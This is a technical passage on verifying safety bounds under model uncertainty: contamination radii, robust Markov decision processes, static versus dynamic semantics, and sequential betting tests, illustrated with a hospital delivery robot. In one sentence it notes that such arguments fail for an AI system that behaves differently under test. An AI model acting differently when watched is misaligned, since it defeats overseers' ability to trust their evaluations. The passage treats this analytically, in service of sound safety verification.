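Hansen and Sargent work out the worst case for a particular decision and check how hard it would be to detect. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) instead sets one radius around the model, small enough that every distribution within it is hard to distinguish from the model. Researchers can then use the same radius to compare several estimators.

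Anderson and colleagues make the unusual assumption that the decision-maker never uses data to improve the model, because telling the alternatives apart would take too long to be worthwhile for someone who discounts the future. They even allow that the base model may be exactly right and the doubts "just in his head". Choosing not to learn is reasonable for an investor, but less so for the operator of a robot fleet that can produce 30,000 runs in a month.

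A bigger problem for safety claims is an alternative that matches the base model for the first 3,000 runs and then predicts certain harm on run 3,001. No test on the first 3,000 runs can detect it, so its detection-error probability is 0.5, the highest possible. Taken literally, the rule has to admit this alternative, which makes the upper probability of harm on the next run 1. The analyst got 0.003 only by considering just those alternatives with a constant probability of harm. Detection errors are therefore a good guide to the size of a steady error, but somebody still has to argue that the error is steady. That argument fails for an AI system that behaves differently under test.

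### Decisions when every model may be wrong

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) distinguishes risk, ambiguity and misspecification. Risk is uncertainty about outcomes when the model is given. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which model in a set is correct, assuming one of them is. Misspecification is the possibility that none of them is. The fixed-member reading deals with ambiguity. On the sensitivity reading, the analyst perturbs a base model out of concern about misspecification.

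Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, work out a decision rule for this situation from axioms about rational preference. The decision-maker has a set $Q$ of "structured" models, each with a scientific rationale, but fears that all of them are wrong. Around these lie "unstructured" models, which have no rationale and serve only as a "protective belt". In the most tractable version, the decision-maker scores each action by

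$$\min_{p}\Big\{ \mathbb{E}_p[u] + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} R(p\,\|\,q) \Big\},$$

where $u$ is the utility of the outcome, $R$ is relative entropy and $p$ ranges over all distributions. The further $p$ lies from the structured models, the larger the term added to its expected utility, so a remote model has to be very bad for the action before it affects the score. A smaller $\lambda$ expresses more fear of misspecification. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, only the structured models count, and the rule becomes the familiar one of maximising the worst case over a trusted set.

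If harm counts as a loss of 1 and the delivery robot's base model is the only structured model, the rule scores a run the same as a guaranteed loss of 0.0032 when $\lambda = 0.5$, and of 0.028 when $\lambda = 0.2$. An engineer could use these scores to compare two designs, but they are not upper bounds on the probability of harm, because the rule excludes no model and only makes models far from the base model count for less. To check that the probability of harm stays below a limit of 0.01, the engineer still needs a set of models with a definite boundary.

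Surrounding a whole set is still useful. The hospital's modellers might trust the interval from 0.2 to 0.6 on ordinary passes but worry about pranksters. If they allow for any behaviour on 1% of passes, the upper probability that somebody steps out is $0.99 \times 0.6 + 0.01 = 0.604$. The credal set for ordinary passes can keep its step-by-step reading, while the extra 1% tests how much depends on that set.

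Someone has to choose $\lambda$, as with $\varepsilon$. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to Ambiguity and Model Misspecification in Dynamic Stochastic Environments*, ask how to carry the chosen value from one environment to another. A value that produces sensible caution in a portfolio problem may produce too much or too little in a hospital.

### What data can refute

Data can refute the base model. If 12 of 3,000 runs cause harm, a harm probability of 0.001 is untenable, because it would produce 12 or more harmful runs less than once in 10,000 such logs. The tipping point is still correct arithmetic about the base model, but it is now irrelevant, and the analyst needs to calculate a new one from a new base model.

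Data can also refute the reason for choosing the radius. Suppose the analyst chose $\varepsilon = 0.01$ because "no more than 1% of runs involve anything the model leaves out". Auditors could review 1,000 runs and count those with a spill, a cable or some other unmodelled event. If they found 30, the reason would be wrong, even if none of the 30 had caused harm. If they found none in 332 runs, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the share is below the tipping point of 0.009, provided that the runs are independent, the share is constant and they would recognise any unmodelled event. An audit like this needs far fewer runs than waiting for accidents does.

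The audit only covers situations the robot gets into. In the games Formenti studies, each player acts on a set of models that the feedback from play can't contradict, so a wrong belief can last indefinitely. A robot that always slows down near doors produces no data on what happens when it passes them at full speed, and the model could be badly wrong about that case without anyone noticing.

The credal set itself cannot be refuted, because drawing a set around a model is not a claim about the world. Someone who adds that the truth lies inside the set is making a claim, and must say whether one member governs every run or the member may change. Each answer is one of the other two readings, and the tests for that reading then apply.

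In a Bayesian analysis with a contaminated prior, the data change how much the contamination affects the conclusions. Suppose the base prior puts all its weight on a harm probability of 0.001, and the analyst allows 1% contamination. If three of 3,000 runs cause harm, the number expected under the base prior, the upper probability that the true value is 0.003 or more falls from 1% to less than 0.07%. If 12 runs cause harm, the upper probability that the true value differs from 0.001 rises from 1% to about 95%. Pericchi notes that such sets of priors generally give less precise answers when the data conflict with the prior.

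The worst contaminating prior in the second case puts all its weight on 0.004, the observed frequency, so nobody could have picked it before seeing the log. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, suggest that fragile conclusions are inherent in classical Bayesian sensitivity analysis when information is finite. There, as here, the analyst computes the worst priors from the observed data. Their examples suggest a trade-off between stable answers and learning from data. If every model in the set has to give the observed data nearly the same probability, the answer is stable but nobody can learn from the data. Relaxing that condition makes learning possible but makes the answer fragile again.

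### The conditional claim and the choice of radius

On this reading, the safety claim is conditional. For the delivery robot, the claim is that if the base model describes at least 99.1% of runs, the probability of harm per run is at most 0.01, whatever happens in the remaining runs. The method proves this conditional but provides no evidence that the base model does describe at least 99.1% of runs.

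An analyst who knows the limit can pick a radius that passes. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$ the robot's upper probability of harm is 0.006, and with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is 0.011. Both radii look cautious, but a report that mentions only the first would mislead. The simplest remedy is to publish the tipping point, which doesn't depend on a chosen radius. A regulator could also fix $\varepsilon$ before anyone does the calculation. Detection-error probabilities leave less room for choice, but the analyst still picks the threshold. Lowering it from 10% to 5% admits more alternatives and could turn a pass into a fail.

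*Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), a history of research on monetary policy, makes the deeper criticism that robust control still has a single model at its centre. It cites Levin and Williams, who warned in 2003 that the resulting robustness "may be somewhat illusory" because policymakers' uncertainty extends far beyond the neighbourhood of one model. It also cites work by Onatski and Williams suggesting that robust policy rules were aggressive because of how researchers had formulated the uncertainty. A robot's behaviour could likewise depend on which uncertainty its designers model, since doubts about the brakes are a reason to drive slowly and doubts about whether the battery will last are a reason to hurry.

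Analysts can repeat the calculation from several base models, or they can use unrestricted contamination, for which the choice of base model hardly matters. The robot's tipping point was between 0.0090 and 0.0099 for base probabilities that differed by a factor of ten. But with unrestricted contamination, allowing for even a small error can break the limit. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that allowing for too many ways a model could be wrong may leave little of value to say about the decision. Unrestricted contamination probably allows for too many when the limit is one in a million and the robot meets people all day, so the engineers would have to show what the robot can't do even when their model is wrong.

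## When the choice of reading changes the verified bound

The systems that verifiers study usually move through a series of situations, each with its own risks. The standard model of such a system is a Markov chain. It has a set of states and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state that doesn't depend on earlier states. The transition matrix is the table of these distributions, with one row per state.

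Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a hospital hall. If somebody is in the way, it swerves into a lane that porters use for trolleys. Otherwise it reaches the far side and the run ends. If somebody is standing in the lane, they guide the robot back into the hall. Otherwise a trolley hits it. Let $q$ be the probability that somebody is in the way in the hall and $r$ the probability that somebody is standing in the lane. The probability $h$ of a collision, starting from the hall, satisfies

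$$h = q\,\big[(1-r) + r h\big], \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{q(1-r)}{1-qr}.$$

If both probabilities are 0.4, then $h$ is about 0.29.

A Markov decision process adds actions. In each state an agent picks an action, and the distribution of the next state depends on both. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. In a robust Markov decision process, the modellers give a set of possible transition probabilities instead of exact ones. The simplest kind is an interval Markov decision process, which has a lower and an upper limit for each probability. For the hall, the modellers might say only that $q$ and $r$ are each between 0.2 and 0.6. Suilen, Badings and colleagues survey these models in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) and note that the verification tools PRISM and Storm already include algorithms for them.

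A set of this kind is rectangular if the distribution chosen for one state and action does not restrict the choice for another. The hall model is rectangular if $q$ and $r$ can take any values in the interval independently, but not if they must be equal. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets the choices for different actions in the same state restrict each other, but not the choices for different states.

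### Robust value iteration

To bound the risk, a verifier can work backwards with robust value iteration. Let $V_n(s)$ be the worst-case probability of a collision within $n$ steps from state $s$. It is always 1 in the collision state. In every other state it starts at 0, and each round updates it by

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \min_{a}\; \max_{p \in K(s,a)} \;\sum_{s'} p(s')\,V_n(s'),$$

where $K(s,a)$ is the credal set for state $s$ and action $a$. Nature picks the worst member for each action, and the agent picks the action whose worst case is least bad.

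In the hall, the worst member is $q = 0.6$, because a person there forces the robot to swerve. In the lane, it is $r = 0.2$, because a person there helps. The worst-case risk from the hall is 0.48 within two steps, 0.538 within four and 0.545 in the limit. Suppose the robot could go through the basement instead, where the risk of a collision is between 0.3 and 0.4. Robust value iteration compares the two worst cases, 0.545 and 0.4, and sends the robot through the basement.

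Finding the worst distribution in the set is easy in an interval model, even with many possible next states. Suilen and colleagues describe a method that sets every probability to its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the next states in order, worst first. Suppose the next state is a collision (probability 0.01 to 0.03), a near miss (0.1 to 0.4) or a clear path (0.5 to 0.9), with current values of 1, 0.3 and 0.05. The lower limits add up to 0.61, which leaves 0.39. Adding 0.02 to the collision and 0.3 to the near miss brings both to their upper limits, and the remaining 0.07 goes to the clear path. The worst-case value is $0.03 + 0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.57 \times 0.05 \approx 0.18$.

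### Static and dynamic semantics

The robot may return to the hall several times in one run. Suilen and colleagues credit Iyengar with naming the two rules nature could follow when this happens. Under static semantics, nature must reuse the distribution it first chose for that state and action. Under dynamic semantics, it may choose a new one on every visit. Nilim and El Ghaoui independently introduced the same distinction, as time-stationary and time-varying models. Static semantics is the fixed-member reading, where the member is a whole transition matrix, and dynamic semantics is the step-by-step reading.

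The word "rectangular" doesn't settle which rule applies. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, point out that researchers have not agreed on one rigorous definition and the definitions in use differ in meaning. The definition they call static applies to a set of transition matrices, and nature may still have to pick one matrix and keep it throughout. The definition they call dynamic applies to a set of laws for the whole process. It already builds in the step-by-step reading, because it requires that any permitted distribution for the next step can be followed by any permitted continuation.

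### When the readings agree

For some questions, static and dynamic semantics give the same bounds. *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Krak, T'Joens and De Bock, 2019) shows this for the probability of ever reaching a given group of states and the expected time until the process gets there. The upper and lower bounds are the same whether a single unknown transition matrix applies throughout or the matrix may depend on the whole history. They are also the same in a game-theoretic version of the model, which defines the bounds through betting instead of through a set of laws.

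The result requires finitely many states and a closed, convex set of transition matrices whose rows can vary separately, which makes the set rectangular. The worst choice is $q = 0.6$ every time the robot is in the hall and $r = 0.2$ every time it is in the lane. Varying these values between visits doesn't make the result any worse. Because the set is rectangular, it contains a matrix with both of these rows, so a single fixed matrix reaches 0.545, the same as the step-by-step bound.

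In outline, the proof for lower bounds starts from the values at which robust value iteration settles when nature now picks the lowest probability. At each state, some row attains the minimum for these values, and together the rows form a matrix in the set. The hitting probabilities of the ordinary Markov chain with this matrix are the smallest non-negative solution of the chain's equations. The settled values also solve those equations, so the hitting probabilities can't be higher than the settled values. They can't be lower either, because the settled values are a lower bound for every history-dependent law, including this chain. For upper bounds, having the smallest solution shows only that the chain's probabilities are no higher than the settled values, so Krak and colleagues need a longer argument. For the upper probability of ever reaching harm, they show that fixed members come arbitrarily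 close to the bound, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that one attains it.

*Hitting Times for Continuous-Time Imprecise-Markov Chains* (Krak, 2022) extends the result for expected times to processes that can change state at any moment. Engineers can use it to bound a system's expected time to failure without deciding whether its transition rates are constant, provided the rates stay within the set.

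Rewards behave similarly. Suilen and colleagues report Iyengar's result that static and dynamic semantics give the same best worst-case reward when the set is rectangular and both the agent and nature use policies that depend only on the current state. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) proves a version for discounted rewards, in which later rewards count for less, that lets both sides use the whole history. The two semantics agree because, once the agent's policy is fixed and depends only on the current state, nature's problem is itself a Markov decision process, whose "actions" are the members of the credal sets. Such a process always has a best policy that depends only on the current state, and in a rectangular set that policy amounts to a single fixed member of the set.

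T'Joens and De Bock prove that the upper and lower expected long-run averages, such as those for the share of time that a machine spends overheated, each have the same limit under fixed, pre-set and history-dependent choices. Their result also requires rows that can vary separately. It further requires a group of states that the process can reach from anywhere and that it has some chance of entering no matter what nature does.

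### Parameters shared between states

Now suppose that $q$ and $r$ are the same number, because the same crowd of visitors passes through the hall and the lane. The robot's risk is then

$$h = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p^2} = \frac{p}{1+p},$$

where $p$ is the shared probability. It is largest at $p = 0.6$, where it equals 0.375. The bound of 0.545 required 0.6 in the hall and 0.2 in the lane, and no member of the set has both. The readings disagreed about the two-day machine for the same reason, since a fixed member had to use one probability after either mode.

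If the shared probability may change at every step, the bound goes back up to 0.545. During the run, the robot is in the hall at the first, third and fifth steps and in the lane at the others, so the probability can alternate between 0.6 and 0.2 as the robot moves. The two places still share one probability at each step, but this no longer lowers the bound. Grand-Clément gives a two-state example in which varying the probability over time in the same way lowers a reward from a positive amount to zero.

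The reading can also change the robot's decision. With one fixed shared probability, crossing the hall has a worst-case risk of 0.375, lower than the basement's 0.4. If the probability can change, the basement is better. A designer who reports only the chosen route and its bound leaves out the assumption on which the choice depends.

### Deadlines and fixed times

Krak and colleagues' theorem is about whether harm ever happens, but safety limits usually cover a fixed period. Over a fixed period, the worst member of the set can depend on how much time is left, and then no single member used throughout is as bad as switching between members.

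Suppose the robot has spilled soapy water outside the canteen. In a busy hour, somebody slips on it with probability 0.5, and otherwise somebody mops it up. In a quiet hour, somebody slips with probability 0.4, and otherwise the spill stays. The credal set contains these two distributions and all their mixtures. Over a single hour, the busy one is worse. Over two hours, the worst sequence is a quiet hour followed by a busy one, which gives

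$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.70.$$

The worst fixed member is the quiet distribution in both hours, which gives $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.64$. With no deadline, a slip is eventually certain under the quiet distribution, so both readings give a bound of 1, which is also valid for two hours but useless.

A common way to handle deadlines is to include the clock in the state, so that "spill in the first hour" and "spill in the second hour" are separate states. Grand-Clément notes that results for models without a deadline then apply. But a single "fixed" matrix now has a different row for each hour, so it can use the quiet distribution in the first hour and the busy one in the second. The readings agree again only because the fixed member has become a pre-set schedule of distributions.

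The bounds under the different readings can differ even more for questions about the state at one particular time. Krak and colleagues note that the bounds always agree for the next step but not in general for later ones. T'Joens and De Bock give a two-state example that could describe a valve. The valve must be closed for the hour after it is open, but after an hour closed it may open with any probability. Suppose it is open in hour 1, and an inspector arrives in hour 4 with a lamp that would make an open valve dangerous.

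Under the step-by-step reading, the valve can stay closed through hours 2 and 3 and then open with certainty at hour 4, so the bound is 1. Under the fixed-member reading, a closed valve always opens with the same probability $u$. The probability that it stays closed once and then opens is $u(1-u)$, which is at most 0.25. This bound rises for later even-numbered hours but never exceeds one half. Under both readings, the valve is open at most half the time in the long run. The choice of reading therefore matters to an engineer worried about the inspector, but not to one worried about total leakage.

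### The order of events

Some specifications depend on the order of events. Suppose a scheduler sends the robot to an isolation ward with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and otherwise to the kitchen. The robot makes three trips, and the specification forbids any visit to the kitchen after a visit to the ward.

Standard tools handle such rules by adding memory to the state, which records whether the robot is "clean" or "contaminated" as it waits for its next trip. Robust value iteration then treats these as two states with separate credal sets. In the worst case, the robot has a 0.6 chance of going to the ward while clean and a 0.8 chance of going to the kitchen once contaminated, so it breaks the rule with probability 0.77. If the scheduler must always use the same probability, the worst case is a 0.5 chance of the ward, and the robot breaks the rule with probability 0.50.

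The original model had one waiting state, so its credal set was trivially rectangular. The added memory split this state in two, and the fixed-member reading now requires both copies to share a parameter. A tool that doesn't enforce this requirement computes the more cautious step-by-step bound, even if the user has selected static semantics.

### What nature sees before it chooses

The bound can depend on whether nature knows the agent's latest action, as with the trolley that blocks one of two corridors. Suilen and colleagues give an example with two actions, $a$ and $b$, and one unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9 that affects them in opposite ways. If nature must choose the probability before seeing the action, its best choice is 0.5, and the agent's expected reward is 75 whichever action it takes. If nature sees the action first, it chooses 0.9 against $a$ and 0.1 against $b$, and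 the expected reward falls to 55.

The set in this example is s-rectangular because it links two actions in one state. Ou and Bi explain that a fully rectangular set in effect lets nature react to the action, while an s-rectangular set makes nature commit before the action is taken. If a verifier enters the example into a tool that accepts only separate intervals for each action, the link is lost and the tool returns 55, even if nature can't see the action.

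Grand-Clément adds the case in which nature must choose before observing even the current state. Only in this case can a link between states affect a step-by-step bound. If nature observes the state first, it can pick the worst member for that state, regardless of what that member implies about other states.

### Agents that learn

The theorems about rewards either assume that the agent's policy depends only on the current state or show that such a policy is good enough. A policy that learns from experience also uses what happened earlier, and its guarantee can depend heavily on the choice of reading.

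In the earlier example, a trolley blocks one of two corridors. A robot makes ten runs, and its goal is to meet the trolley as rarely as possible. It could toss a coin on every run, or toss a coin on the first run and then take whichever corridor was clear on the previous run. Nature chooses the probability that the trolley is on the left before each toss.

| Assumption about the trolley | Coin toss every time | Corridor that was clear last time |
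|---|---|---|
| Always in the same corridor | 5 | 0.5 |
| On the left with one fixed, unknown probability | 5 | 5 |
| Any probability, chosen anew for each run | 5 | 9.5 |

*Expected number of blocked runs out of ten, in the worst case.*

If the trolley never moves, the robot can be wrong only on the first run. Grand-Clément uses an example with this structure to show that the best policy may need memory. If a porter places the trolley at random each day, the worst-case probability is 0.5, and past runs contain no useful information. If the trolley's position can depend on past runs, learning makes things worse, because the robot's next choice is predictable and in the worst case the trolley blocks it on every run after the first.

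In the middle row, the set also includes everything between "always left" and "always right". This makes it convex, and the coin toss is then as good as any policy under either reading. Grand-Clément proves more generally that, for discounted rewards and a closed, convex, s-rectangular set, some policy that depends only on the current state achieves the best guarantee, whether or not nature can change its choice. So a guarantee that improves because the agent learns must rely on gaps in the set or links between states. But even with a convex rectangular set, a verifier checking one particular learning policy can get very different bounds under the two readings, as the last column shows.

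### Multi-environment models and the cost of computing

A model in which the trolley is always on the left or always on the right is a multi-environment Markov decision process, a short list of complete models with the same states and actions, one of which is true throughout. Suilen and colleagues mention robotics as an application, where each environment is a world the robot may have to act in. The fixed-member reading applies to these models by definition. Their sets are usually not rectangular, because choosing an environment fixes every row at once.

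Finding the policy with the best worst-case reward in such models is NP-hard even for two environments, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every case and most computer scientists believe none exists. A simpler question is whether some policy reaches a target with probability one in every environment. Suilen and colleagues report that answering it takes polynomial time for two environments but is PSPACE-complete, and so probably harder still, when the number of environments is unlimited.

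For general sets that aren't rectangular, even checking a single policy against the worst fixed member can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof due to Goh and coauthors. It uses the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a map of places and one-way roads has a round trip that visits every place exactly once. In the model, nature chooses the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads out of each place must add up to one, and so must those of the roads into it. The agent has no choices and earns 1 whenever it is at the starting place.

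Nature therefore minimizes the reward by keeping the agent away from the start for as long as possible. The condition on incoming roads means that the average time to return can't exceed the number of places. Nature can achieve the lowest conceivable reward only if the agent always takes exactly that many steps to return, which requires a round trip through every place. A fast method for computing the worst-case reward would therefore also solve the route problem quickly. The difficulty comes from the condition on incoming roads, which links nature's choices at different places.

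The same check takes polynomial time when the set is closed, convex and rectangular, so verifiers have a strong practical reason to treat every set as rectangular, whatever they believe about the world.

### Which sets allow dynamic programming

Robust value iteration is a form of dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by solving one small problem per state. Researchers have looked for sets that link states but can still be handled this way. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that a closed, convex set must be s-rectangular, meaning it has no links between states, for dynamic programming to give the exact value under its worst fixed member for every policy, reward, discount and starting point.

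The choice of reading does not change the bound when a single member of the set is the worst at every state. In the hall with a shared probability, this condition fails because 0.6 is the worst value in one place and 0.2 is the worst in the other. Dynamic programming then returns a risk of 0.545, which no fixed member produces. For any convex set that lacks some combination of rows, one can choose rewards for which the missing combination changes the bound.

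Without convexity, dynamic programming can work even when the set isn't rectangular. Grand-Clément and colleagues give an example with five transition matrices, four at the corners of a square and the fifth at its centre. Dynamic programming still works because the centre is never the only worst case. It can also work for other non-rectangular sets when the reward depends only on the current state and action, not on the next state. An example is a set in which every row is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, each of which can vary separately. In these cases, the worst-case reward is the same as for the smallest rectangular set that contains the original, so the links between rows don't improve the bound, though they may describe the world more accurately.

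The rectangular extension of a set is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Running robust value iteration on the extension always gives a valid bound for the original set, because the extension only adds possibilities. If that bound meets the limit, the verifier can stop. If it doesn't, the verifier still needs the hard computation to determine whether the failure is real or comes from combinations that the original set excludes.

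### Estimating under one reading and verifying under another

Analysts often mix the readings. They estimate a credal set from a log, assuming that the transition probabilities are fixed, and then compute the worst case with robust value iteration, which allows those probabilities to change within the set at each step.

This is sound if the probabilities are fixed. A confidence set contains the true transition matrix with probability at least $1-\delta$, and whenever it does, the true risk can't exceed the verified bound. Grand-Clément sets as an exercise the corresponding result for rewards, that the policy achieves at least its worst-case reward with at least the probability that the set contains the truth. The analyst can use the same data to choose the policy, because a set that contains the truth gives a valid bound for every policy at once.

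The bound is looser when the analysis allows the probability to differ between the hall and the lane. Suppose an analyst has observed somebody present on 400 of 1,000 occasions and uses the 95% confidence set from 0.357 to 0.443 for both places. Robust value iteration gives a collision risk of at most 0.338. If the analyst also required the probability to be the same in both places, the bound would be 0.307. If the probability is exactly 0.4, the true risk is 0.286.

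Verified bounds become even more cautious for large models. If an analyst estimates 1,000 rows separately and wants all the sets to be right with 95% probability, they can simply allow each set an error probability of 0.00005. With 1,000 observations per row, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 0.073 instead of 0.043. Robust value iteration also sets every row to its worst limit simultaneously, although independent estimation errors would rarely all be that unfavorable at once.

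Such a bound does not cover changes that move the probability outside the confidence set. The verifier let the probability vary at each step, but only within that set, which the analyst had estimated by assuming no change. If the crowd grows until the probability that somebody is present is 0.6 in both places, the risk is 0.375, above the verified bound of 0.338. The log may also combine observations from places with different probabilities. Suppose that half of the 1,000 observations come from the hall, where the true probability is 0.5, and half from the lane, where it is 0.3. The pooled frequency is again about 0.4, but neither true value is in the confidence set, and the actual risk is 0.41.

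In the reverse mixture, an analyst accepts that the probabilities may change from step to step but verifies only fixed members. Suppose experts say that the shared probability of meeting somebody may vary, but always stays between 0.2 and 0.6. The analyst tries every constant value in that range, finds a risk of at most 0.375 and approves the robot under a limit of 0.4. If the probability is then 0.6 whenever the robot is in the hall and 0.2 whenever it is in the lane, the risk is 0.545, which exceeds the limit even though every probability stayed within the experts' range. Checking only fixed members is safe when one of the agreement theorems applies, for example when the question is whether harm ever happens, the rows can vary separately and the robot's policy has no memory. With a shared parameter, a deadline or a policy that learns, the analyst has to verify the case where the probabilities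 change.

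## Testing the readings by betting against the model

A log can often help show whether the probabilities change. The tests described so far either fix the number of passes in advance or shuffle a finished log. Neither suits a robot in service, because its operators look at new data every day and want to stop the robot as soon as something is wrong. Tests in the form of bets let them look as often as they like. The idea comes from the view that a credal set describes only how an agent would bet, which seemed to be the account least able to support a safety claim.

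### Prices for bets

Peter Walley treated a credal set as a list of prices, and Miranda explains his theory in these terms in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*. The lower expected value of an uncertain payoff is the most somebody would pay for it, and the upper expected value is the least they would sell it for. For example, a ticket might pay £1 if somebody steps out in front of the robot on its next pass through the hospital corridor. Modellers whose probability interval for this event runs from 0.2 to 0.6 would buy the ticket for up to 20p and sell it for 60p or more. They would do neither at prices in between.

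Walley's theory requires such prices to be consistent. Miranda describes a game-show contestant who pays €5,000 for one prize and €5,500 for another. Both prizes depend on the colour of the same ball and together are never worth more than €10,000, so the contestant loses at least €500 whatever the colour. Prices that come from a credal set can't lead to a certain loss like this. They can still be bad, and they don't describe how people come to step out or how one pass relates to the next.

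We can test the prices by making the modellers trade at them. In *Randomness is inherently imprecise*, de Cooman and De Bock (2021) treat this as a game, following Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk. Before each pass, a forecaster announces an interval, and a sceptic then picks any bet that the interval's prices allow. If the sceptic gets rich without ever going into debt, the forecaster's prices were probably wrong.

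The reading determines which bets the forecaster has to accept. On the step-by-step reading, the forecaster trades at 20p and 60p before every pass, whatever has happened so far. The fixed-member reading commits the forecaster to more bets. For example, suppose the holder of a ticket on two successive passes receives £1 if nobody steps out on the first and somebody does on the second, and pays £1 if it happens the other way round. With one fixed $p$ and independent passes, both orders have probability $p(1-p)$, so the ticket is worth nothing and the forecaster should give it away. On the step-by-step reading, $p$ could be 0.2 on the first pass and 0.6 on the second. The ticket would then be worth $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.40$, so the forecaster would charge 40p.

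### Test supermartingales, e-processes and Ville's bound

Suppose a bettor starts with 1 and has capital $M_t$ after $t$ passes. This capital is a test supermartingale for a set of laws $\mathcal{M}$ if it is never negative and

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[M_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}\big] \le M_{t-1} \quad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{M} \text{ and every } t.$$

In words, if any law in the set is right, no single bet gains on average.

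Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the probability that such a bettor gets rich by luck. If the model is right, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 0.05. To prove this, suppose the bettor stops as soon as the capital reaches 20. The expected capital after $n$ passes is still at most 1. It is also at least 20 times the probability of having reached 20 by then, because the capital is never negative. So that probability is at most $1/20$ for every $n$, and therefore for the whole infinite run. As *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) notes, the bound holds under every law in the set.

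An operator who raises an alarm at 20 can therefore check after every pass and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the robot's whole life.

The proof only uses the expected capital at the moment of stopping. An e-process keeps this property and drops the condition on each separate bet. It is a running measure of evidence $E_t \ge 0$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_P[E_\tau] \le 1 \quad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{M} \text{ and every stopping rule } \tau,$$

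so Ville's bound applies to it too. *Betting on Bets* (2026) gives an equivalent definition, that for each law $P$ the e-process stays at or below some test supermartingale for $P$. Different laws may need different test supermartingales. That freedom turns out to decide whether one can test the fixed-member reading at all.

### A bet against the limit of 0.6

Suppose somebody really steps out on 70% of passes, independently. A bettor who buys $\lambda$ tickets at 60p for each £1 of capital gains 40p per ticket if somebody steps out and loses 60p if nobody does. The average growth of the logarithm of the capital is

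$$0.7\ln(1+0.4\lambda) + 0.3\ln(1-0.6\lambda).$$

This is largest at $\lambda = 5/12$, which means staking a quarter of the capital each time. A win then multiplies the capital by 7/6 and a loss multiplies it by 3/4, so the logarithm grows by about 0.0216 per pass on average, which is $\mathrm{kl}(0.7,\,0.6)$, the relative entropy from the discussion of fixed members. Since $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, the capital reaches 20 after about 140 passes on average, but roughly one log in ten reaches 20 within 45 passes, and one in ten needs more than 280.

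A bettor who stakes half the capital each time stakes too much and would lose money in the long run, even though the model is wrong and every bet is favourable. A bettor who doesn't know that the true frequency is 0.7 can divide the initial capital into parts and use a different stake for each. The total is still a test supermartingale. With four equal parts, the total is at least a quarter of what the best of the four stakes would have produced from all the capital, and that stake makes up the factor of four in about 64 passes.

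Capital of 20 counts against both the step-by-step reading and the fixed-member reading, because neither allows a chance above 0.6. *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses* (Clerico, 2026) proves that for every e-process that tests the step-by-step reading, some bettor who makes one simple bet per pass always has at least as much capital. That bettor raises the alarm no later than the e-process on any log, so testing this reading doesn't require a more complicated method.

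This is easy to see for a single pass. Suppose a valid bet turns £1 into $e_1$ if somebody steps out and $e_0$ if nobody does, with $e_1 \ge e_0$. Its expected value is highest at $p = 0.6$, so $0.6e_1 + 0.4e_0 \le 1$. Starting with £1 and buying $e_1 - e_0$ tickets at 60p each therefore leaves the bettor with at least as much in both cases. Clerico's result also implies that allowing the probabilities between 0.2 and 0.6 doesn't change these tests, since any e-process that is valid when the probability on each pass must be 0.2 or 0.6 is valid for the whole interval.

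Small violations take much longer to find. If the true frequency is 0.61, the best constant stake needs about 14,300 passes. *Power one sequential tests exist for weakly compact $\mathscr{P}$ against $\mathscr{P}^c$* (2026) shows that, for independent draws and a suitably closed set such as this interval, a single test eventually rejects the set with probability one whenever the true distribution is outside it.

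### Why bets on single passes can't detect a change of member

Now suppose the analyst wants to test whether $p$ is fixed. Let $M(h)$ be the bettor's capital after a history $h$, and let $M(h1)$ and $M(h0)$ be the capital after one more pass on which somebody does or doesn't step out. For the capital to be a test supermartingale under the fixed-member reading, it has to satisfy

$$p\,M(h1) + (1-p)\,M(h0) \le M(h) \quad \text{for every } h \text{ and every } p \in [0.2,\,0.6].$$

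This condition allows $p$ to change from one pass to the next, and it is exactly the condition for the step-by-step reading. So any bettor who can't gain on average against a fixed member can't gain when the member changes either. Such a bettor can still profit from a frequency of 0.7, but not from a drift from 0.3 to 0.5.

*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) proves this for sets of laws in general. If a process is a test supermartingale under two laws, it is also one under any law that follows the first for a while and then switches to the second, even if the decision to switch depends on the data. Each bet is made under one of the two laws, and the bettor does not gain on average under either. The same holds for any number of switches.

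For independent draws with $p$ between 0.2 and 0.6, unlimited switching produces exactly the history-dependent laws. It can produce any of them by following, after each history, the fixed member with the required probability for the next pass. It can't produce anything else, because the next probability is always a value in the interval or an average of such values, which is also in the interval. Ramdas and colleagues note that a set closed under switching is closely related to the rectangular sets in robust Markov decision processes. A test supermartingale therefore has the same problem as robust value iteration, which also replaces a set of fixed members with everything switching can produce.

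Their example allows every $p$ from 0 to 1. Switching then yields every possible law for a binary sequence, including laws that give probability one to a particular log. Capital can't rise along a log that is certain to happen, and every log is certain under one of these laws, so capital can't rise at all. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for much broader sets of distributions, where test supermartingales that use the full history have no power to detect a shift from one distribution in the set to another.

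### An e-process that detects the change

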